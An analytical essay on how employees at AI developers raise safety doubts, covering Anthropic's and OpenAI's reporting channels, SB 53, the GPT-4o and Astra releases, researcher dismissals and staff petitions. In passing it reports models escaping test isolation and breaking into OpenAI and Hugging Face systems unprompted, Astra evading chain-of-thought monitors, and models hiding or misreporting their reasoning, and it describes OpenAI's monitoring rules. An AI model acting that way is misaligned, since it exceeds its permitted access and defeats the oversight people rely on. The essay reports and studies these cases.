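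The choice of recipient matters because the officer also approves deployments and rules on what the policy means. Someone who thinks a release broke the policy will often be complaining about a decision the officer made. According to an analysis by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) of the separate document in which Anthropic sets out the details, anonymous reports go through NAVEX, an outside company's reporting tool. The channel also seems to be open to research partners and organisations that evaluate the models.

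Anthropic must investigate each report promptly, document what it finds and correct any breach it confirms. The board hears about all these reports every quarter, including those the company could not substantiate. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may also tell the public.

Anthropic promises to protect people who make reports from retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of a company, to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. In February 2026 it added a way for employees to ask informally about a possible violation, which it announced the following month (Anthropic, 2026). That should help people who aren't sure whether what they have seen breaks a rule and don't want to accuse a colleague to find out.

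The timetable suits a slow problem better than an imminent launch. A report filed at a random point in the quarter will wait, on average, more than six weeks for the next regular board update. The policy does not require a launch to wait for an investigation, so the security engineer who files a report on Monday might not get a thorough answer until after Thursday's launch.

### A release that breaks no rule

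The engineer's report might not qualify in any case. Suppose the latest risk report describes the delayed monitoring system as a safeguard. The policy requires Anthropic to either keep to that description or track and report any noteworthy departure from it, usually in its next risk report. The company should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. If the delay is temporary and the company records it, a launch on Thursday without the monitoring could still comply. The engineer would have a clear breach to report only if the company failed to track or disclose the change.

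The evaluator who is worried about the biology tests has even less to report, because the policy contains no general rule against testing an earlier version. The senior staff who disagreed about the August rating were in the same position. The people entitled to make the decision had made it, so the staff could not report it as noncompliance. The independent review of the policy that Anthropic commissions about once a year would not help them either, because it checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

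AIWI points out that the noncompliance policy is not a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic has said that other policies, which were not public when AIWI wrote, cover breaches of the law and other misconduct. None of these policies covers an employee's belief that a lawful, compliant release is unwise. An employee who believes this can tell a manager or, if a risk report is being prepared, say so in feedback on it.

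Keeping the channel narrow makes sense because an investigator can establish whether the company shared a report with 200 people, but can't confirm in the same way that a 2 per cent risk is too high. If staff used the channel for every disagreement about risk, reports of genuine breaches might be overlooked. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission deals with this problem by having a separate procedure for professional disagreements, which Anthropic's policy lacks.

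### California's requirements

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers part of what Anthropic's policy leaves out. The governor signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Anthropic addresses the law in separate documents because its policy uses "catastrophic risk" more loosely than the statute does.

Large frontier developers must provide an anonymous channel. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law requires a "reasonable internal process" and specifies some of what it must include.

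| | Anthropic's noncompliance channel | SB 53's internal channel |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Staff, and apparently some outside partners | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What they can report | Potential breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act |
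| What the reporter hears back | No fixed schedule in the main policy | Monthly updates on the investigation and the response |
| What senior people hear | Quarterly updates to the board, and prompt notice of serious confirmed breaches | At least quarterly reports to officers and directors, except any whom the reporter accuses |

SB 53 lets an employee report a danger even if the company has followed all its own rules. She only has to believe in good faith that her information indicates one. But the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. One of these is expert-level help with making a biological weapon.

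The law also protects employees who take such information to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a person inside the company with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause for their belief, which is a higher standard than good faith. If an employee sues and shows that her disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. This reduces the problem of proving a manager's motive, which came up at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

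The security engineer is probably covered, if her monitoring is meant to catch critical safety incidents. A lawyer or a sales manager at the same meeting probably isn't, even if they have seen something alarming. The evaluator's job clearly qualifies, but the doubt may not. The evaluator knows only that nobody has run the biology tests on the final model. To report a specific and substantial danger, the evaluator would have to believe that the missing tests would have found one.

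## Release approval at OpenAI and other developers

California's law lets staff report a danger but does not specify who must approve a release. At OpenAI, the evaluator worried about the biology tests would want to reach the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders that reviews risky models. The group can recommend against a release but can't stop one.

### Who recommends and who decides

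OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers a model's abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it makes an existing route to severe harm much easier, and the Critical level if it creates a new one. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

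Before a release, staff run automated tests and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. The advisory group decides whether the model has reached a threshold or needs closer study, for instance by expert red-teamers. If the model has reached a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, in which they explain how the harm could happen, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones.

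OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. These leaders can also decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which cannot "filibuster". They appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair, who has the final say on the group's decisions. The group could therefore make a favourable recommendation even if most members had doubts. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, but does not promise to record how individual members judged the case.

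The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. These powers are a check on the chief executive if the directors learn of a disagreement in time.

Other employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, except for highly sensitive parts. They don't receive it unless they ask, and OpenAI does not promise to provide it before the launch. They can also raise concerns about a breach of the framework "or about its implementation". This scope is broader than that of Anthropic's channel for reporting breaches, and the evaluator could argue that testing an old version of the model is poor implementation.

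In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI now has to write down why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. This could help the security engineer from the imaginary launch meeting. If the written reasoning relies on monitoring, she can point out that the monitoring won't be running on Thursday, without having to prove that the model is dangerous.

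### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, in May 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post article *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test* reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risk into a single week to meet a date set by its leaders. Staff had complained at the time, and one person told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had also sent out invitations to the launch party before the testing began.

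A company spokeswoman replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the testing team also denied skimping on the tests, but said staff had agreed afterwards not to do it that way again. So the two sides largely agreed that the tests had been rushed, but disagreed about whether they had been good enough.

That September The Wall Street Journal gave a harsher account. It reported that researchers had nine days for testing and worked 20 hours a day. Their results suggested that the model was safe enough to release, but they had no time to double-check them. People familiar with the project said that a later analysis found the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. The company's published system card rated persuasion as a medium risk, and OpenAI's rules allowed release at that level. In 2025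 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks covered by its framework.

OpenAI has also described a much longer period of testing. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, it reports that more than 100 outside red-teamers worked on various snapshots of GPT-4o, with access for several months before the launch. Both accounts can be true, because outsiders could have spent months on early versions while staff had only days for the formal tests. The red-teamers' work on those snapshots doesn't show how well the final tests went.

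Senior managers knew about such disputes. Fortune (2024) reported that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team. Unlike NASA's launch officials in 1986, people near the top of OpenAI heard the complaints, but the company still went ahead with the launch on schedule.

*OpenAI exodus* recounts that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led a team working on the control of future AI systems, left the day after GPT-4o's release. Leike wrote that safety culture had "taken a back seat to shiny products". By August, around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left in the preceding months, according to Fortune. These departures don't show that GPT-4o was unsafe, since Leike's complaints were broader and included a lack of resources for his team.

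### An agreement that staff could not mention

Days after Leike left, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said his shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

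Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained such a provision and bore his signature. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, and released them from the promise not to criticise unless it had been mutual.

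Former employees are useful critics because they know a lot and no longer depend on their manager. While the agreements were in force, outsiders could not tell a satisfied former employee from one who stayed quiet to protect her savings. If current employees knew what they would have to sign when they left, they might also have been less willing to start an argument that could end in their leaving.

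OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and now directs employees to it in its framework. The company promises to track reports, investigate them appropriately and correct any breaches it confirms. A written policy helps staff find out where to report a problem, but they will also judge the channel by what happens to colleagues who speak up.

### Hugging Face and the August pause

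In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well some of its models could hack. It reduced the models' safeguards so testers could see their full abilities. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

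In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) also described a model built for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had not caught. In response, OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests. Employees who use a model every day may see such problems before the evaluators do, which is a reason to include them in any poll on readiness.

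Around this time it became unclear who was responsible for assessing the largest risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among senior staff on other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that nobody disputes that the work was divided. The arrangement could work well, but if a doubt doesn't fit clearly within one subject, it might not be obvious who below Jain is responsible for it.

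On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, its next major model, had Critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level.

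OpenAI gave more detail on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The pause was partial, because some work on Astra continued where it met the new security requirements.

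OpenAI's explanations of the pause differ slightly. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time the company had stopped any development over safety, and quotes OpenAI as saying that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the company had paused training after the Hugging Face incident to harden its training systems. The incident and Astra's abilities were probably both reasons for the pause, but OpenAI has not explained how much each mattered.

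Staff opinion may have mattered too. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. Several senior people had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Freedman is an outsider, so this is only an informed guess. If he is right, managers responded to the risk of losing people they needed, and a junior tester who was easy to replace would have had less influence.

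OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it declared that Astra was its first Critical model and that the model's safeguards were sufficient, and it released Astra two days later. In 2025 the company had expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it was still rewriting the framework in mid-August. The 2025 version had left the safeguards for Critical models to be specified later, so an employee who thought Astra's safeguards were too weak had no previously published standard to judge them against.

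### The new requirements

OpenAI adopted stricter safety requirements during these weeks, mostly for training and internal use:

- Software that runs code written by a model must be isolated, and riskier work needs extra barriers between it and the internet.
- Automated monitors must watch all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. For Astra, they must watch every use of tools.
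- If a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.
- Models such as Astra must pass an alignment evaluation before internal use.

The 30-minute rule addresses a problem that engineers faced before the Challenger launch, when they had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. At OpenAI, an engineer who gets an alert can stop the activity if nobody has shown it to be harmless. But only an automated alert triggers the rule, so it doesn't help an evaluator who has doubts about a launch. The company estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing costs of the work it covers.

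The alignment evaluation is a marked change from OpenAI's practice a year earlier. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI answered that outsiders had completed their safety tests after the model was already in broad internal use. The alignment evaluation comes early enough to block internal use, although it is the company's own.

In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a system for tracking and disclosing cases in which models behave in ways their developers did not intend, along with six reports from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, add that the company was introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally. Late that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers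 should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases, like those used in aviation, an aspiration.

OpenAI disclosed one serious weakness in Astra. The company spots misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this was harder with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". So one of OpenAI's most senior people could express this doubt in public. Within a month,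 the company had dismissed two researchers who worked on the same problem.

### Three dismissals

On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

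OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations, but did not disclose the specifics (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

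The three researchers replied on 8 October with a letter to the board's safety committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, each gives a different account of what happened:

- Korbak says that he followed the company's policies as they then stood, while OpenAI was still writing the rules for an investigation without precedent. He said separately that the company told him, but did not put in writing, that it had fired him over the way he communicated with METR.
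- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He says that he consulted his managers, board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says that she asked the IT department to remove it, that it failed to do so, and that she reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes.

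According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), three fired employees allege that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this. The three deny leaking details of Astra's design to The Information and say its article undermined their work.

The two sides disagree about whether the researchers broke any rules and about the company's motive. They might partly be describing the same events, since Korbak could have sent METR something that he thought his job allowed and that OpenAI considered a breach. Deciding who was right would require seeing the messages and the rules in force when he sent them, and OpenAI has published neither. The company may have good reasons for withholding them, since the messages could contain trade secrets or private information about staff.

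David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson was well placed to compare what staff knew with what the company published, but "broken" is too general for outsiders to check. Under the agreements OpenAI used until 2024, he might have lost his shares for saying so.

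### What other staff learn from a dismissal

A dismissal can discourage other staff from speaking up even if the company had a good reason for it, because colleagues see someone leave but usually don't see the evidence. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that her company punishes people who raise safety concerns. She then hears that three safety researchers have gone, and nobody explains exactly why. She thinks this would have a 30 per cent chance of happening in a given year at a company that punishes objectors, and a 3 per cent chance at one that doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that hers is the first kind becomes

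(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.03) ≈ 0.53

If a company that punishes objectors dismisses one in five of them, an employee's risk of being dismissed for speaking up rises from 2 per cent to about 11 per cent. Someone willing to accept a 5 per cent risk would have spoken up before but will now keep quiet. This could happen even at a company that has never punished anyone for an objection.

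If the company gave detailed evidence of a serious breach, the employee would learn little from the dismissal about which kind of company she worked for, because either kind would dismiss someone for that. Her estimate would stay near 10 per cent. A company that can't publish the evidence could let someone staff trust examine it and report whether the dismissal was justified.

Staff who fully believe OpenAI may also become more careful. If a colleague lost her job for crossing a line that nobody can define, the safest course is to stay well away from it, perhaps by sharing less with METR or declining an interview. Outside evaluators depend on such conversations. The three researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside organisations. Clear rules would help even if the company was right about the three.

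Earlier disputes can add to employees' fear. In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. According to KFGO, an American radio station, the company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". Employees who can't judge her case or that of the dismissed researchers may still notice that both involved people who worked on safety. The researchers may have added to the fear themselves, since Wang warned those still at OpenAI that "you could be next, without being told why".

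Another argument for firmness is that OpenAI can't trust outside evaluators or its own safety staff with wide access to its secrets if nothing happens to people who misuse that access. If the three did break clear rules, keeping them might have led executives to share less with every safety researcher, who would then have had fewer doubts to report.

There is little evidence so far of what staff did. Korbak and colleagues write that the dismissals have made their former colleagues "afraid to speak". They probably still hear from friends at the company, but they have a stake in the dispute. In their letter, they identify no report that anyone withheld and give no figures. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) covers the company's response to the claim. Forlini describes continuing argument among OpenAI's staff, so not everyone had fallen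 silent.

In the summer, before the dismissals, 394 employees signed a public petition on "pacing" AI development, a term that Wang says she coined and that OpenAI adopted. The petition suggests that many staff were willing to take a public position, but it is weaker evidence of whether one person would feel safe objecting to a particular launch in October.

OpenAI could find out by comparing surveys from before and after 1 October, if it has them, or the number of people who agreed to speak with METR. The number of internal safety reports would be harder to interpret, because it could fall if people were afraid or if the summer's problems had been fixed. It could also rise just because the company introduced a new reporting process in September.

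### Who approves releases elsewhere

Other large developers also leave release decisions to senior people inside the company. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* describe these decisions in varying detail.

| Developer | Who approves, under the 2025 framework | What the framework leaves open |
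|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council | Which body has the last word on a given model |
| Meta | A leadership team, which can also demand more tests or safeguards | Who belongs to the team |
| Microsoft | The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Which officers decide on a given model |
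| xAI, now part of SpaceX | No named approver, although the company plans to give each risk an owner | Who can stop a release |

Microsoft's executives receive a written recommendation with the case for releasing the model, and staff can report concerns about the framework anonymously. At xAI, an employee with doubts might know who is responsible for the risk but not who will decide on the launch. None of the four frameworks provides for a poll of the people who tested the model.

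Companies disclose less about internal use than about public releases. In the Future of Life Institute survey, one developer other than OpenAI said it had no formal risk management requirements for broad internal deployment, while another said it required the same effort as for a public release. The published answers include responses from Google DeepMind and xAI, but none from Meta or Microsoft.

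### The December deadline

Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that the six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. Microsoft is not among the six.

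Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so companies may choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. The promises are also easier to abandon than a law. Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member, has pointed out that OpenAI worked to weaken or defeat state proposals that would have required outside audits.

An auditor could privately interview the staff who tested a model and compare their views with what the approvers heard. For that to work, employees would need to know in advance what they are allowed to tell an auditor, and OpenAI and Korbak still disagree about that.

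## Staff opinion gathered outside the company

Staff at AI developers have already shared their views without being asked by auditors. In July 2026, more than a thousand of them signed a public statement about the pace of AI development. In November, others told a reporter that their companies' unreleased models were too dangerous to release. A nonprofit has also invited staff at six companies to answer an anonymous survey.

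### A petition that employers supported

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Its signatories warned that once AI systems do AI research, progress might become too fast for people to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*).

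All the signatories worked at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). These included small companies such as Thinking Machines and Inherent. The list includes recruiters and account executives as well as researchers. On 28 July, the day the statement came out, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list as *Pacing the Frontier*. It has 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

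Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) calls the people on the list "verified signatories", which implies that somebody checked where they worked, but the statement does not explain how. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it. The organisers knew more about some signatories than they printed. An OpenAI employee known online as Roon said that he had signed with his real name and that the organisers preferred the pseudonym. People who signed anonymously are still listed with their employer's name, and they may have had to trust the organisers with their real names.

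Signing carried little risk at the two companies with the most signatories. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In Kuran's model, support from leaders increases the reputational benefit of joining in, so a few people may have signed without caring much. Still, nearly one in four signatories withheld their names, and nobody has collected their reasons.

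The wording also makes it hard to tell how worried the signatories were. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz praised the statement's deliberate ambiguity because it let people with very different views of the danger sign. The signatories' comments show these differences. One Anthropic employee did not believe the pace of development was dangerous yet. Another called it "insane and suicidal" to build systems smarter than people without knowing how to control them. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good if governments did it badly, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one.

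The statement was better suited to correcting wrong guesses about what colleagues think. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because it would help establish "common knowledge" that the industry might need to coordinate. The website's running total of signatures showed people in the industry how many others agreed, roughly as reading out a tally of six would at the imaginary launch meeting. But the signatories had agreed on something much vaguer than whether to launch on Thursday.

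### What share of staff signed

Andrew Trask compared the number of signatories on the evening of 28 July with staff numbers from LinkedIn. By his count, which Mowshowitz reproduces, 546 of 5,567 employees at Anthropic had signed (9.8 per cent), compared with 350 of 10,473 at OpenAI (3.3 per cent) and 199 of 10,219 at Google (1.9 per cent). The Google percentage is the least reliable because the staff number seems to cover only Google DeepMind, while the signatories included people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business.

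None of these percentages shows how many staff agreed with the statement. Some of the 90 per cent of Anthropic's staff who had not signed by that evening must have opposed it, but others may not have heard of it or may never sign petitions. The organisers also seem to have concentrated on well-known people. Mowshowitz points out that far more than 4 per cent of the biggest names signed.

A petition can come much closer to a vote. In November 2023, about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman, whom it had just dismissed. He was back within days. The demand was specific and the number of staff was known, so it is clear that about 90 per cent of staff signed. But a letter with that much support puts pressure on the people who haven't signed, because their colleagues can see whose names are missing. The share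 who signed may therefore overstate how many privately wanted him back.

### The right to warn

Employees took a greater risk with the earlier "right to warn" open letter. Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published it in June 2024, a few weeks after news broke that OpenAI had been asking departing employees never to criticise it. Eleven had worked at OpenAI, and all four who still did signed anonymously. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's chief scientist could openly sign a request addressed to the government and supported by his employer.

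The 2024 signatories argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives" to limit oversight, The Spokesman-Review reported. They wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism over risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted protection for people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

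In CASMI's *The Open Letter*, a critic at Northwestern University complained that the signatories had written about non-disclosure agreements instead of describing the dangers of AI. That is fair if the letter is read as evidence about the technology, since it contains little. But people who could lose their savings for criticising a company have good reason to deal with that threat before they describe their worries. We can learn almost nothing from thirteen signatures about how common such worries were at the time.

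### "Many employees"

On 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. The report cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said the models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some of the most advanced ones hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

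Some of the sources feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and employees at more than one company felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Neither reply includes an estimate of how many staff had these doubts.

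The article can't provide that number either. Anthropic and OpenAI had about 16,000 employees between them on LinkedIn in July. If there were 25 sources, and all of them were employees with doubts, they would make up less than 0.2 per cent of the staff. Some were not employees. To support the word "many", the sources had to describe their colleagues' opinions, and a person's impression of those depends on where she works. A safety researcher who mostly talks to other safety researchers could easily conclude that everyone is worried.

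Interviewing more people in the same way would not solve this, because people with doubts are more likely to talk. Suppose half of the staff think the models are unsafe to release and are twice as likely as their colleagues to speak to a reporter. Two-thirds of the employees she interviews will then have doubts. The share will also be two-thirds if only 10 per cent of the staff have doubts but are 18 times as likely to speak, since (0.1 × 18) / (0.1 × 18 + 0.9) = 2/3. She therefore could not tell from her interviews how common doubts are among the staff unless she knew how much more likely doubters were to talk.

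The article is better evidence that a serious argument was going on. It had two dozen sources, a large number for a story of this kind, and the employees among them spoke less than two months after OpenAI's October dismissals gave staff a reason to be careful. People had also voiced related worries under their own names. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead approvingly quoted Amodei's remark that AI development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". The same month, Axios described an "existential debate" inside OpenAI.

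Staff were already debating the models at work, so some of the doubts that reached the press may not have been private. The executives may have known about them and disagreed. The public learned in November that the disagreement existed, as it did when NASA's head of safety and chief engineer voted against launching Discovery in 2006. But NASA published who had objected and why, whereas readers of the November article could not tell whether the doubters had tested the models or had only heard about them.

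It is also unclear what the doubters thought their companies should do instead. One idea under discussion was to keep the strongest models for internal use. That would stop outsiders from misusing them, but it would do little about a model that deceives the people who run it. Anthropic's spokesperson likewise said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A company would need to know whether an employee who thinks a model is unsafe to release considers it safe enough to use internally or thinks internal use is the greater danger.

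### A survey from a whistleblowers' group

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) survey is the most deliberate attempt by an outside group to find out what staff think. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta can take part. The core questions take about five minutes and an optional extension takes about ten. The survey asks whether staff know of concerns that someone could raise, what stops people from raising them, how companies evaluate them and which channels exist for reporting them. AIWI developed the survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions.

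An anonymous survey on the open internet has to keep out people who don't work at these companies without learning who the respondents are. AIWI tries to do this partly through how it recruits respondents. The survey also includes questions that seem trivial but that only an insider should be able to answer, and AIWI looks for contradictory answers and odd patterns in how people move through the pages. These checks should catch a casual prankster, but probably not a former employee or a current one who answers twice.

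To protect respondents, AIWI uses no cookies, does not record internet addresses and advises people to avoid their work devices. Every question is optional, including the one about their employer. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but elsewhere says it monitors "metadata on survey completion" to detect fake responses. It may mean only that it collects nothing that could identify a person, but frightened employees read such promises closely, so AIWI should say exactly what it keeps.

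AIWI has promised to publish a report, but there are no results on its survey page. Any results will come from people who trusted a group that campaigns for whistleblowers, and such people may have had worse experiences than their colleagues. AIWI says it will not compare or rank companies. That gives respondents one less reason to exaggerate, but it also means that an executive at Anthropic or OpenAI could attribute a bad average to other companies.

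### Three measurements of different things

| | Petition | News report | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose to take part | Staff willing to endorse a fixed text | People willing to talk to a reporter, some from outside the companies | Staff who heard of the survey and trusted AIWI |
| Denominator | Rough staff numbers from LinkedIn | None | Staff of six companies, although respondents need not name theirs |
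| Subject | The pace of the whole industry | Unreleased models at two companies | How companies handle concerns |
| What followed | Endorsements, but no decision about a particular model | No decision publicly linked to it | No decision publicly linked to it |

Politicians paid the most attention to the petition. Josh Gottheimer, a member of Congress, backed it a week after it appeared, in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree on a framework for pacing themselves, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that by mid-September major developers had backed Amodei's essay urging companies to slow down, but governments still disagreed about what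 to do.

OpenAI paused some of its training that summer, but Altman attributed the pause to the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in had also alarmed many of the petition's signers, so it would be easy to mistake the pause for a response to the petition.

### Keeping the argument inside

Companies have good reasons to want staff to argue about unreleased models in private. An engineer who explains why a model is unsafe may have to describe which monitors it can evade or what it can break into, and an attacker could use that information. Training details would help competitors. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so an employee's belief that the company can't sell its best model might count as inside information. Colleagues may also argue less openly if they expect to be quoted in the news, and executives may respond to leaks by sharing a model's test results with fewer people.

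The right to warn signatories accepted part of this argument, agreeing that staff should avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an anonymous internal or official route once an adequate one exists. They replied that companies could not expect staff without such a route to stay silent. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the thirteen signatories, had left OpenAI after he "lost hope that they would act responsibly".

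That reply doesn't explain *Pacing the Frontier*, because a perfect internal channel would not have given its signatories what they wanted. They thought no company could safely slow down alone, so they asked a government for help. The sources in November were worried about whether to release or train a particular model, which executives could decide themselves. If the sources had already told the executives and lost the argument, the internal channel had delivered their concerns, and they rejected the executives' answer. If they were afraid to tell the executives, or expected nobody to listen, the channel had failed. A safer way to report would help frightened staff, but not people whose objections the executives had already heard.

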